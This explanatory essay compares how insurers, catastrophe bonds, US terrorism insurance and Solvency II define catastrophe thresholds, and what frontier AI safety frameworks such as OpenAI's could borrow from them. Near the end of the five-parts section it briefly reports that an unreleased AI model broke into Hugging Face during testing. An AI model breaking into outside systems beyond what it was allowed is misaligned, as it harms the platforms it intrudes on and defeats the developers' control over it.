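# How insurers, bond markets and disaster agencies define catastrophe, and what AI safety frameworks can borrow

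## What a catastrophe threshold is

A catastrophe threshold is a preset level above which an institution treats an event, a risk or a capability as catastrophic. Insurers use thresholds to decide which losses belong to one disaster and how much of the loss another party will pay. Governments use them to decide when to provide disaster aid. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also been setting thresholds for harm their systems might cause.

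A catastrophe threshold depends heavily on its purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people could therefore count as catastrophic under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but fall short of severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI explains that the *Preparedness Framework* reflects its own evolving approach to the most serious risks, and so may define catastrophe differently. This is reasonable, but it means that each threshold is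 a decision about which events deserve a particular response, and readers can't judge whether it is a good one without knowing what that response is.

Deaths, financial losses, air pressure and hacking skill all vary by degrees, with no natural point where catastrophe begins. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of expert discussions at the AI Action Summit, opens with the question of how many hot days make a heatwave. A threshold turns such a quantity into a yes or a no, and most of the benefit comes from setting it beforehand. A government and an investor can agree on a number before hurricane season starts, but after a hurricane the government wants the payout, the investor wants to keep the money, and each can make a respectable argument. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, see a similar benefit for AI companies, because a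 written limit makes it harder to reason one's way to a more convenient view of acceptable risk.

Two nearly identical storms can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, a drawback the parties agree in advance to accept. Michael Bennett, head of derivatives and structured finance at the World Bank's treasury, said in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), "The parameter isn’t the fine print, it is the print."

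### Harm, risk and capability

A harm threshold is a line drawn in deaths, injuries or money lost. The $1 billion in OpenAI's legal document is one.

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. In US aviation, to take an example from Koessler and colleagues, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Written out, a risk threshold has the form

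*P*(harm of size *s* or worse, per unit of exposure) ≤ *p*

and a harm threshold supplies only the *s*. "More than 50 deaths" tells a company which outcomes to worry about. It leaves open whether a one in a thousand chance of them each year would be tolerable. Aviation regulators have answered that kind of question, and anyone can work out what the answer implies: at the limit, a fleet flying ten million hours a year should expect one such failure in a century. British nuclear regulators use two lines. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

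A capability threshold is based on what an AI model can do, as a proxy for the harm it could cause. OpenAI sets one for biology and chemistry at the point where a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This threshold is easier to apply because nobody needs to estimate how many novices would try or how many would succeed, but it therefore doesn't account for either number.

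Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to support them. They recommend that companies state the risk they would accept, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for launch decisions. (They give a smaller role to training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, as a first filter for models that need a closer look. The EU's AI Act uses a figure of 10^25 operations.) Using an accepted level of risk to set capability thresholds requires someone to trace the path from a capability to a probability of harm, and the experts at the summit described translating between the two levels as an unsolved problem.

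Some of those experts also doubted that the approach used in aviation and nuclear power could work for AI at all, because AI systems are new, keep changing, have little history of accidents and are general-purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That reply addresses the objection about novelty, but it is weaker against the one about generality, because a reactor has one job and its designers can list the ways it might fail.

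### Insurance, reinsurance and AI safety policies

An insurer collects premiums from policyholders and promises to pay for specified kinds of losses. This works well when losses happen separately, because everyone's premiums cover the few people whose houses burn down. But a hurricane can damage thousands of insured houses in an afternoon, so insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, which pays some or all of their losses above an agreed sum, the attachment point. Catastrophe bonds pass the same sort of risk to investors, who put up money at the start, collect interest, and lose some or all of the money if a disaster meets the bond's payout condition, called the trigger.

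A frontier AI safety policy is a company's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it looks for in its most advanced models, what findings would cross a threshold, and what it will do if that happens. OpenAI credits the evaluation group METR with first proposing such policies. At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. The policies began as voluntary, but some now also serve as compliance documents under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Unlike an insurance contract, a voluntary safety policy has no counterparty who will complain if the company fails to do what it promised.

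### The five parts of a threshold

Every threshold has five parts: a quantity to measure, a level at which it counts, an aggregation rule for what to group as one event, a determining party that decides whether events have crossed the threshold, and a consequence if they have. The table lists these parts for the hurricane bond in the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) and for the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, the higher of two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

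| Part | Jamaica's 2026 hurricane bond | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | A storm's central air pressure and its track | What a model can do in cyberattacks |
| Level | A separate pressure for each of 19 boxes on a map | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out novel attacks from a high-level goal alone |
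| Aggregation rule | Each storm counts separately | OpenAI assesses each covered deployment; it has no rule for adding harms together |
| Determining party | Moody's RMS, an outside calculation agent | An internal Safety Advisory Group advises, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board may reverse the decision |
| Consequence | Jamaica receives between 30% and 100% of $200 million | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

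Both quantities are stand-ins for harm. The bond has a parametric trigger, which depends on a physical measurement rather than on losses, so it can pay quickly. The World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica Cat Bond*, on an earlier bond of the same design, says payment will arrive within weeks because nobody has to assess the country's real losses. A capability threshold provides something more valuable, a warning before any losses occur. In both cases, the quantity measured can fail to match the harm it stands for.

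The levels are much less alike. For the bond's 2024 predecessor, Artemis, a news site that covers catastrophe bonds, reported levels of 950 and 940 millibars in two of the boxes. A modelling firm can use numbers like these to calculate the odds of a payout. For the 2026 bond, the chance of any payout is 3.86% a year, about once in 26 years, and the chance of a full payout is 1.08%. Investors can then decide whether the return is worth the risk. OpenAI describes its level in words such as "many" and "hardened", and gives no probability of harm at that level. It sets pass marks for its automated tests beforehand, but it treats them only as indications and decides whether the level has been reached by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

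Aggregation rules determine whether separate losses count as one event, and a good deal of money can depend on them. The World Bank (2026) lists Jamaica's trigger as "per occurrence", so two storms that each fall slightly short trigger no payout, however much damage they do together. OpenAI's legal document uses the words "a single incident" in the same way. If a model helped a thousand criminals steal $10 million each, the damage would total $10 billion, but no single theft would come near the $1 billion threshold. An aggregation rule is needed to determine whether the thefts count as one incident.

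The party that determines whether the bond pays out is separate from those who gain or lose by it. The US National Hurricane Center supplies the pressure and track data, Artemis reports, and Moody's RMS does the calculation. The separation is imperfect, since Moody's RMS also modelled the risk for the same deal, but neither Jamaica nor the investors can decide what the pressure was. OpenAI, by contrast, tests its own models. Its leadership appoints the members of the advisory group and can decide without them. Outside evaluators may take part when they are available and OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it. OpenAI therefore decides whether a model is Critical even though it has the most to lose from that finding, though this does not show that its judgments are wrong.

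A threshold also sets a consequence for crossing it. The bond pays on a sliding scale, but the minimum is 30%, so a pressure reading one millibar below the line triggers a $60 million payment. OpenAI's response at the Critical level is a halt, which has no sliding scale, although the company can decide what safeguards would end it.

The company can also change the threshold. Jamaica's terms are fixed for four years, and neither side can rewrite them while a storm is approaching. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, after finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level and after another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still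 applied the existing threshold and rated Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity. There are good reasons to revise a policy when the technology outruns it, but a threshold is valuable largely because it is set beforehand, and it loses some of that value if the company can change it as a model gets close.

### Acting after harm and acting before it

The Jamaican bond pays out after a storm, and most disaster aid works the same way. The aviation limit and OpenAI's capability thresholds are meant to prevent harm. Both kinds of threshold have the same five parts, but the determining party has very different evidence. It can measure a storm that has already happened, whereas it has to forecast an AI catastrophe, allowing for what people might later get the model to do. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models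 as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Investors in a hurricane bond would never accept this rule, because they would have to pay for storms that only might have been strong enough. The rule makes sense for prevention as long as a false alarm does less harm than a miss.

In a preventive policy, the harm threshold also helps decide which capabilities a company tracks. OpenAI has to act well before thousands of people die, so a capability threshold triggers its response. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it dropped persuasion as a category, saying the risks did not fit its criteria, which include severe harm. OpenAI's legal document does cover harmful manipulation. Changing a harm threshold can therefore add a whole class of risk to a policy or remove it, even if no event ever comes near the number.

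Mistakes are also harder to detect in an AI threshold than in a bond's. If a bond doesn't pay after a destructive hurricane, everyone can see both the damage and the missing payout. Jamaica limits the cost of such a miss by also holding budget reserves, credit lines and other insurance, and by using the bond only for the rarest and most severe storms. If an AI company holds back a model and nothing terrible happens, the outcome doesn't show whether the threshold was well placed or needless. If the threshold lets a dangerous model through, the mistake may become clear only when the model causes harm.

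The text of a contract, law or policy shows what its writers intended, including what they chose to leave vague, but not whether the threshold is in the right place. Payout records and statistical studies of past decisions are better evidence of that. Xuan You's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* recounts that Jamaica's 2024 bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl, despite significant damage, and paid in full after Hurricane Melissa the following year. Disputes help expose a threshold's weak points, because people with money at stake look for them. They tend to fight over the aggregation rule or the determining party's discretion, where the wording left room for disagreement. Insurers and disaster agencies have decades of such evidence, while AI developers have plenty of text but only a short record of thresholds in use. For now, tests, surveys and expert estimates have to provide much of the evidence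 that payout records provide elsewhere.

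## How insurers define a catastrophe

Insurance has no single definition of a catastrophe because different groups need one for different purposes, and each purpose has its own written rule. Claims managers want to know when to send extra staff to a region, and reinsurers need to know which losses they have agreed to share. The US government has to decide when to help pay for losses from a terrorist attack. European regulators want each insurer to survive all but the very worst years.

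### Property Claim Services

Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk, and its predecessors have identified US catastrophes since 1949. PCS gives each one a serial number, and insurers tag their claims with it so that PCS can add up losses across the industry. According to Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS* (2022), PCS assigns a number when it believes an event is likely to cause more than $25 million of insured damage and to affect a significant number of policyholders and insurers. The second requirement excludes, for example, a $100 million explosion at a factory covered by one insurer.

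Harry White, PCS's head of commercial strategy, described the rule slightly differently in Artemis' *How PCS integrates Contributor, Verisk, and Public Data to define industry losses*. He said PCS must expect a loss above $25 million, an effect on the majority of the insurance market, and a significant number of claims. A majority is a stricter test than a significant number of insurers, and neither version defines a significant number of claims. The $25 million threshold applies to a forecast loss. PCS tracks storms, asks insurers in the area what they are seeing, and decides on the number long before anyone knows the final cost.

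The dollar threshold was $1 million for the first three decades, $5 million from 1982, and has been $25 million since 1997. The Insurance Information Institute's *Insurance Handbook* (2021) attributes the increase to inflation and to building in disaster-prone areas. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so some storms that would have fallen short then now qualify. These changes make it hard to compare counts of catastrophes over time. Time's article *Insurance* counted 13 catastrophes in 1965 under the $1 million definition and called it the second-highest total in history.

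PCS sets the level at C$25 million in Canada, $2 billion in Japan and $250 million for cyber catastrophes worldwide. It began covering Japan after Typhoon Jebi, when reinsurers and investors wanted a reliable figure for very large losses, and it polls a panel of 15 to 20 companies there instead of surveying the whole market. Japan's level is 80 times that of the United States because of what customers need and what data PCS can collect, not because Japan tolerates more disaster. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that PCS adopted a $5 million level for terrorist attacks in the United States that year to match the minimum in federal law.

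Insured losses can also be a poor guide to how bad an event was. The 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka killed more than 250 people, but PCS did not designate them a catastrophe because the insured loss would not reach $25 million, the threshold for its global terrorism service. PCS also does not count uninsured property, most public property, or flood losses covered by the US government's flood insurance programme.

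Once PCS has designated an event, it surveys insurers and tries to get data from companies that together hold at least 70% of the premiums in each affected state. It then scales the result up to the whole market. In an example from Verisk's guide, insurers with 80% of the personal property market report $1 billion of losses, and PCS estimates a total of $1.25 billion. Commercial losses are harder to estimate because they are few and large, so the insurers that have not reported may have nothing similar on their books, and PCS uses its judgment. In the same example, insurers with 58% of the commercial market report $1.3 billion. Dividing by market share would give $2.24 billion, but the guide's estimate is $1.6 billion.

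PCS usually publishes a first estimate about two weeks after the event. It surveys insurers again after larger catastrophes, and generally closes the estimate when two surveys in a row produce the same estimate. That took four months for Hurricane Irene and about two years for Hurricane Katrina. Revisions can be large. According to headlines collected by Insurance Insider ILS, PCS raised its figure for Hurricane Helene by 14% in February 2025, to $14.6 billion, and then to $15.3 billion by April. Such changes matter more now than when PCS's customers mainly wanted help setting reserves, because some catastrophe bonds and reinsurance contracts pay out according to its estimates.

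### One event or two

Catastrophe reinsurance usually has an upper limit as well as an attachment point. If *S* is the loss from one event, *A* the attachment point and *L* the limit, the reinsurer pays

min(*L*, max(0, *S* − *A*))

The formula applies separately to each event, so the total payment depends on how the parties group the losses. If they split one loss into two events, the insurer bears the losses up to the attachment point in each, and it receives nothing if neither part exceeds that point. Splitting a very large loss can help the insurer, because it may be able to claim up to the limit twice.

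After the Palisades and Eaton fires burned parts of the Los Angeles area in January 2025, the California insurer Mercury General had to decide whether to treat them as one event or two under its reinsurance contract. Artemis' *Mercury says TBC whether LA wildfire losses one event or two* explains that the reinsurance covered up to $1.29 billion per event above the first $150 million. Mercury could combine fires within a 150-mile radius into one event, or treat them as two because PCS had given each fire its own designation. PCS designations, which were created to track claims, had therefore given Mercury an option in a private contract. Verisk's *Southern California Fires* (2025) noted that the definition of an event could noticeably change how insurers and reinsurers split the cost.

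Counting the fires as two events looks much better for Mercury at first. Mercury General's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts its expected payments to customers at about $2.2 billion in total. Suppose, for simplicity, that each fire accounts for half. If the fires count as one event, the loss exhausts the reinsurance and Mercury pays $910 million itself. If they count as two, both losses fit within the limits and Mercury pays only the first $150 million of each.

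But Gabriel Tirador, Mercury's chief executive, called two events "less likely", according to Insurance Insider US's *Mercury ‘less likely’ to classify Palisades and Eaton as two events*. Tirador's reason was that Mercury might recover 40% to 70% of its Eaton losses through subrogation, which means claiming the money back from whoever was legally responsible for the fire. Recoveries normally reduce the loss before anyone applies the reinsurance formula. On the same even split, Mercury's cost would be:

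| Share of Eaton losses recovered | Treated as one event | Treated as two events |
|---|---|---|
| None | $910 million | $300 million |
| 40% | $470 million | $300 million |
| 70% | $150 million | $300 million |

If the fires count as one event, the loss is so far above the limit that Mercury keeps the first $760 million of any recovery. If they count as two, the reinsurers get the benefit. The best definition for Mercury therefore depended on a lawsuit or settlement unrelated to how the fires burned. The table leaves out Mercury's share of the upper part of a second loss, which is at most $52 million, and the charge for restoring cover that a loss has used up. Mercury General (2026) reported paying $101 million to restore its cover.

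### The hours clause

Most catastrophe reinsurance contracts treat losses as one event only if they come from the same cause and fall within a set number of consecutive hours. *Landmark Commercial Court decision on COVID-19 BI loss aggregation* (Menzies, 2024) lists standard periods of 72, 96 and 168 hours, with up to 504 for some perils. Some contracts also limit the area an event can cover. A US wording reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Loss Occurrence Clause in Contracts* confines an event to one state and its neighbours.

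The insurer usually chooses when the period for counting losses as one event begins. For example, Verzekeringsbedrijf Groot Amsterdam's *Contract of Reinsurance 2023-2026*, a contract for the company that insures Amsterdam's municipal vehicles, allows 72 hours for storms and earthquakes and 168 hours for most other events. The insurer may pick the date and time, and may divide a longer event into several, as long as the periods do not overlap and none begins before its first recorded loss.

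To see what the choice is worth, suppose an insurer has reinsurance that covers losses above $100 million, with a limit too high to matter and a 72-hour clause. A storm lasts six days and causes insured losses of $20 million, $30 million, $70 million, $80 million, $40 million and $10 million on successive days, for a total of $250 million.

| 72-hour period chosen | Losses inside it | Reinsurer pays |
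|---|---|---|
| Days 1–3, then days 4–6 | $120 million, then $130 million | $20 million + $30 million = $50 million |
| Days 2–4 | $180 million | $80 million |
| Days 3–5 | $190 million | $90 million |

In the last two rows, the losses outside the chosen period are too small to reach the attachment point. The insurer would start the period on day 3 and collect $90 million. If the contract required the period to start with the first loss, the insurer would collect $50 million from the same storm. With no time limit, it would collect $150 million.

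The insurer makes this choice after it knows the losses, so it can choose to its own advantage. That advantage is limited, because the insurer cannot change the dates of the losses or the length of the window. The reinsurer also agreed to the arrangement in advance and can include its cost in the premium.

The clause works less well for losses that build up slowly. A damaged factory may lose six months of trade. That loss would be divided among about 60 periods of 72 hours, and none of them would be likely to reach the attachment point. Menzies says the market therefore treats the whole interruption as happening at the moment of the damage.

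A contract can specify 72 hours exactly and still leave unclear what has to happen in that time, because the word for the cause of the losses is more open to argument. Some contracts use "event" and others "catastrophe". Menzies recounts that reinsurers adopted "catastrophe" after finding themselves exposed to losses from long winter freezes. They hoped the word would limit cover to short, violent disasters, but an English judge later rejected that reading.

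### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

In the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the U.S. Congress found that, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers lacked the information for "statistically valid estimates of the probability and cost of future terrorist events". The act required insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and promised that the government would share large losses. Because Congress had no reliable probability to use, it set thresholds in dollars and gave an official the power to decide which attacks count. AI developers have a similar problem estimating risk, so they can learn from this approach.

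The government pays only after four conditions are met:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General.
2. The attack causes more than $5 million of property and casualty insurance losses. Below that, the Secretary may not certify it.
3. Insured losses from all certified attacks in the calendar year exceed $200 million, the programme trigger.
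4. The individual insurer's losses exceed its deductible, which is 20% of the premiums it earned the year before on the lines of insurance covered.

The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $500 million in losses would bear the first $200 million and get $240 million of the remaining $300 million from the Treasury. Payments stop when total insured losses for the year reach $100 billion.

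The $5 million minimum applies to a single act, while the $200 million trigger applies to the combined losses from all certified acts in a year. Several medium-sized attacks could therefore reach the trigger together, whereas two storms that each fall just short of the threshold in Jamaica's bond cannot be combined to meet it.

The criteria for certification are much less precise than the dollar amounts. The act must be violent or dangerous, must cause damage in the United States (or to certain US aircraft, ships and missions abroad), and must be part of an effort to coerce civilians or influence the government. It must also be "an act of terrorism", which makes part of the definition circular. The Secretary cannot delegate the decision whether to certify, and nobody can challenge it in court either way.

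No Secretary has certified an attack, and the government has never paid a claim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* from September 2025. Even the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people and injured hundreds, was not certified. The law counts only commercial property and casualty insurance, not health or life insurance, so the cost of treating injured spectators would largely fall outside it. An attack can therefore injure many people and still be too small to certify. Certification alone would not have brought federal money after Boston, because the programme trigger at the time was $100 million of insured losses.

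Concerned about delay, Congress ordered the Treasury in 2015 to study the certification process for the federal terrorism insurance programme and to write rules with a timeline. *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization* (Recamara, 2026) reports that a House bill would tighten the deadlines. Congress intended the programme to last only until private insurers could manage the risk, but it is still renewing it more than two decades later. The programme is due to expire at the end of 2027. Both chambers passed seven-year extensions in 2026 but differed on key thresholds, according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026). *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the House passed an extension on December 8 that went to the President for signature.

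### The one-in-200-year loss

Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers' finances, approaches catastrophe from the other direction. It asks how much an insurer could lose in a very bad year, and requires it to hold at least that much capital. Formally, the capital must cover losses over the next year with 99.5% confidence:

*P*(loss greater than required capital, within one year) ≤ 0.005

The Solvency II capital requirement is an unusual risk threshold because it specifies only an acceptable probability, leaving the insurer to work out the corresponding loss. The aviation limit also specifies the accident. An insurer whose capital falls below the requirement must send its supervisor a recovery plan within two months and normally has six months to comply again.

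The calculation covers losses from falling investments, defaults and operational failures as well as claims. Because it adds up all losses in a year, it doesn't require a separate definition of a catastrophe. But an insurer counting on reinsurance must still work out how its reinsurance contracts would group those losses.

Insurers can't estimate a one-in-200-year loss directly from the historical record. PCS's US data go back 77 years. If each year has a 0.5% chance of such a loss, a record that long has only about a one in three chance of containing even one. Old losses are also a poor guide to what the same storm would cost after decades of new building. In a 2001 monograph on how insurers manage catastrophe risk, the American Academy of Actuaries called the shortcomings of historical experience clear and said that insurers had widely adopted catastrophe models to set hurricane and earthquake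 rates.

A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible years. It generates storms or earthquakes, estimates the damage to each insured building, and applies the terms of the policies. In a run of 10,000 simulated years, the one-in-200-year loss is roughly the 50th largest. The result depends on assumptions about how often severe events occur, how well buildings withstand them and what repairs will cost.

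The Los Angeles fires show some of the uncertainty in modelled losses, even when the event is known. In January 2025 Verisk estimated the insured loss at $28 billion to $35 billion. This included a 13% to 26% rise in rebuilding costs from the surge in demand and an added 5% for debris removal, but excluded smoke damage. By April, PCS's survey-based figure was $35.7 billion, just above the range. Verisk's estimate was respectably close, and the omission of smoke may explain the gap. But a capital model has to estimate both the frequency and the cost of fires that have not happened, without a later survey to check the results against.

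A single percentile also doesn't show how large the losses beyond it could be. PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) reported that standard models put the one-in-100-year hurricane loss in Texas at about $40 billion. It then considered a hurricane of one-in-100-year strength striking different parts of the coast. Most landfalls would cause fairly modest losses, but one near Galveston or Houston would cost insurers more than $50 billion, and the worst would cost more than $150 billion. Under Solvency II, two insurers can likewise need identical capital even if one would fail narrowly in the worst 0.5% of years and the other would fail by billions.

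### Who decides, and with how much discretion

| Rule | Determining party | Its stake in the answer | Discretion left |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS designation | PCS | Sells its data to the industry but pays no claims | Forecasting the loss, and judging what is "significant" |
| Hours clause | The insurer picks the period | Receives the payment | When the clock starts, and whether to split a long event |
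| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | The Treasury Secretary | The government pays | Whether an attack that meets the dollar minimum is terrorism |
| Solvency II | The insurer calculates, and a supervisor oversees it | A lower estimate means less capital to hold | The model and its assumptions, if the insurer uses its own |

Wide discretion can be harmless if the party using it has little to gain. PCS makes more judgments than an insurer applying an hours clause, but it has no direct reason to prefer a high or low figure, and its later surveys can expose a bad first estimate. An insurer choosing its 72 hours has a strong reason to favour itself, but the contract limits this by leaving it only a few things to choose.

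The Treasury Secretary has wide discretion to refuse certification and a reason to do so, since refusing can save the government money. Congress presumably accepted this because it could not list every form of terrorism in advance, and because an official answerable to the President seemed a better judge of motive than an insurer or a data company. Insurers therefore have to set prices without knowing how a Secretary would decide, and with no past certifications to guide them.

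Under Solvency II, an insurer can calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula written into EU law or with an internal model that reflects its own business better. Because the internal model may also produce a lower requirement, the insurer needs its supervisor's approval before relying on it, which guards against self-interest. OpenAI also assesses itself under its *Preparedness Framework*, but it does not need a supervisor to approve its method first.

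## How catastrophe bonds decide when to pay

Investors in a catastrophe bond hand over their money at the start and lose some or all of it if a disaster crosses a set threshold. The market for these bonds passed $66 billion for the first time in November 2026 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*). Before anyone invests, the bond's arrangers have to settle what will be measured, who will measure it, and how much investors will lose for each possible result.

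### Where the money sits

The sponsor of a catastrophe bond is the party that wants protection, usually an insurer but sometimes a reinsurer, a government or an ordinary company. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of protection against Florida hurricanes for three years. It sets up a special purpose company that exists only for this deal. This company sells $100 million of bonds to investors and signs a reinsurance contract with the insurer. It then puts the investors' money, called collateral, into safe assets such as US Treasury securities.

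Investors receive a regular payment, the coupon, made up of interest on the collateral and a premium the insurer pays for protection. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* (2026) put the premium at about 5.2% a year in February 2026, down from roughly 11% in early 2023. At 5.2%, the insurer in this example would pay $5.2 million a year. If no hurricane meets the trigger in three years, investors get their $100 million back. If one does, the shell sells some or all of the collateral and gives the proceeds to the insurer, and the investors lose that much of their principal.

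Cummins, Lalonde and Phillips (2000), in *The Basis Risk of Catastrophic-Loss Index Securities*, explain that the separate company keeps investors from losing money merely because the insurer goes bankrupt. The insurer benefits too, since the cash is there before the storm. A conventional reinsurer might be unable to pay after a disaster that hits many of its customers at once. (The World Bank's bonds for Jamaica do without a shell, because the World Bank issues them itself.)

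The price of this arrangement can be far above the average loss. Cummins and colleagues found that the median premium on bonds of the late 1990s was 6.8 times the expected loss. At that multiple, a bond expected to lose 1% of its principal a year paid investors 6.8% above Treasury rates. They suggest several possible reasons, including the difficulty of reselling the bonds, uncertainty in the loss estimates, and the worry that a sponsor with a bond in place might become careless about its losses, a risk that depends on the choice of trigger.

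### Four kinds of trigger

With an indemnity trigger, the bond pays if the sponsoring insurer's own claims from, say, a hurricane are high enough. The insurer adds up those claims itself, so it produces the number that determines whether it is paid. Some sponsors let an outsider decide what counts as a catastrophe, so they can't classify a run of bad weather as one themselves. Verisk's *Lazy Days of Summer* (2016) counted about $700 million of new indemnity bonds that relied on PCS for that decision.

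An industry-loss trigger uses an estimate of losses across all insurers. PCS supplies most of these estimates in the United States, and a company called PERILS does the same for Europe. A sponsor whose business is spread differently from the market's can ask for a weighted version:

*L* = *w*₁*I*₁ + *w*₂*I*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*I*ₙ

Here *I*₁ is the industry's loss in the first region, *w*₁ is the weight the parties give it, and so on. An insurer with 4% of the market around Miami and 1% everywhere else would want Miami's losses to count four times as much. The parties can also weight by type of business, such as homes and offices. Artemis reported that more than half of the cover using PERILS estimates had custom triggers like these. They come close to matching a sponsor's losses while requiring it to disclose much less about its business.

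With a modelled-loss trigger, the parties agree on a computer model of the sponsor's property before the deal begins. After a disaster, a modelling firm enters measurements of the actual storm or earthquake, and the bond pays according to the loss the model estimates. *Mickey Mouse and Moral Hazard* (Doherty and Mahul, 2000) points out that the bond pays this estimate even when the sponsor's real loss is different.

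A parametric trigger depends on physical measurements of the event, not on losses. Doherty and Mahul's main example is a bond for the Oriental Land Company, the owner of Tokyo Disneyland, whose payout depended on the magnitude, location and depth of an earthquake, so nobody had to inspect the park. Usually a public agency takes the measurements and an outside firm applies the formula. For Jamaica's bond, these are the National Hurricane Center and Moody's RMS.

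The four types also differ in speed. The World Bank announced a full payout on November 7, 2025, ten days after Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, according to *Record $24.7B ILS Issuance Drives 2025 Market Growth* (2026). Even parametric bonds can involve some waiting. Cummins and colleagues note that an earthquake's magnitude is available almost at once, but the distance from a hurricane's centre to its strongest winds takes longer to establish.

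Industry-loss bonds have to wait for a loss estimate from PCS or PERILS, and PCS took about two years to close its estimate for Katrina. The law firm Walkers still thinks these bonds can pay sooner than indemnity bonds because their trigger is neutral (*Constructs in Industry Loss Cat Bonds*, 2024). With an indemnity bond, the sponsor has to work through its claims first, and it may be disputing some of them with its customers.

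### The payout formula

Most bonds pay on a sliding scale between two points. If *L* is the loss, *A* the attachment point and *E* the point at which investors lose everything, then

payout = principal × min(1, max(0, (*L* − *A*)/(*E* − *A*)))

The fraction measures how far the loss has risen from *A* towards *E*. The max keeps the payout from going below zero, and the min keeps it from exceeding the principal. Apart from the scaling, reinsurers use the same formula for a loss above an attachment point and up to a limit.

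Suppose the $100 million bond has an industry-loss trigger with *A* = $10 billion and *E* = $15 billion, and a hurricane causes $12 billion of insured losses across the industry. The loss exceeds *A* by $2 billion, which is 40% of the $5 billion between *A* and *E*, so the bond pays out 40% of its principal, or $40 million. Each further $1 billion of industry losses would add $20 million, until the payout reached $100 million.

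These numbers would suit an insurer with 2% of the market. If it also suffered 2% of the losses, it would lose $200 million when the industry lost $10 billion, and $300 million when the industry lost $15 billion. The bond would then cover exactly its losses between $200 million and $300 million. But hurricanes don't hit every insurer in proportion to its market share.

| Industry loss | Insurer's loss | What it needs from the bond | What the bond pays | Difference |
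|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $240 million | $40 million | $40 million | None |
| $12 billion | $290 million | $90 million | $40 million | $50 million too little |
| $12 billion | $150 million | Nothing | $40 million | $40 million too much |
| $9.5 billion | $290 million | $90 million | Nothing | $90 million too little |

The last column shows basis risk, the chance that a trigger's result doesn't match the insurer's loss. In the second row, the storm came ashore where the insurer had sold many policies. In the third, the storm mostly missed the insurer's policyholders. In the fourth, the insurer lost heavily in a hurricane, but losses across the industry fell slightly short of the attachment point.

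An index can be right on average and still protect an insurer poorly, because overpayments don't make up for shortfalls. The insurer has little need for an extra $40 million after a mild year, but a $90 million shortfall comes just when it has to pay its customers.

The formula works for the other triggers with a different *L*. In an indemnity bond, *L* is the insurer's own loss, with *A* and *E* at $200 million and $300 million. In a parametric bond, it might be a wind speed. RMS's *Unpacking Basis Risk* (2017) takes the simple case of a payout that rises in a straight line with the wind speed at one location. To test this trigger, a modeller simulates many storms and plots each one's loss against its wind speed at that location. If the points form a narrow band, wind speed predicts the loss well. If they are widely scattered, the sponsor can expect some payouts that don't match its losses.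 The sponsor can learn this before issuing the bond.

### A sliding scale or a single step

The parties could instead agree that the bond will pay all $100 million if industry losses reach a set level, such as $12 billion, and nothing otherwise. The insurer would then get $100 million if PCS estimated the loss at $12.05 billion, but nothing if the estimate were $11.95 billion. Under the sliding scale, the same difference would change the payment by only $2 million.

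The step makes measurement errors 50 times as costly, but only when the loss is near the step. Suppose every industry loss between $10 billion and $15 billion is equally likely, and PCS's estimate is $100 million too high. Under the sliding scale, this error raises practically every payout in the range by $2 million. With the step, it raises the payout by $100 million, but only if the true loss falls in the $100 million just below $12 billion, which is one-fiftieth of the range. The average payout error is therefore the same under both designs, but the step concentrates it in a few large errors.

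That concentration makes disputes more likely, because neither side would spend much on lawyers and expert witnesses over $2 million, but they might well go to court over $100 million. Both sides also have more reason to pressure whoever produces the estimate when a tiny change would decide the whole payout. Mariah Re, a bond covering US tornadoes, ended in a lawsuit over how to count the losses, even though the amounts were not especially close to a single step in the payout.

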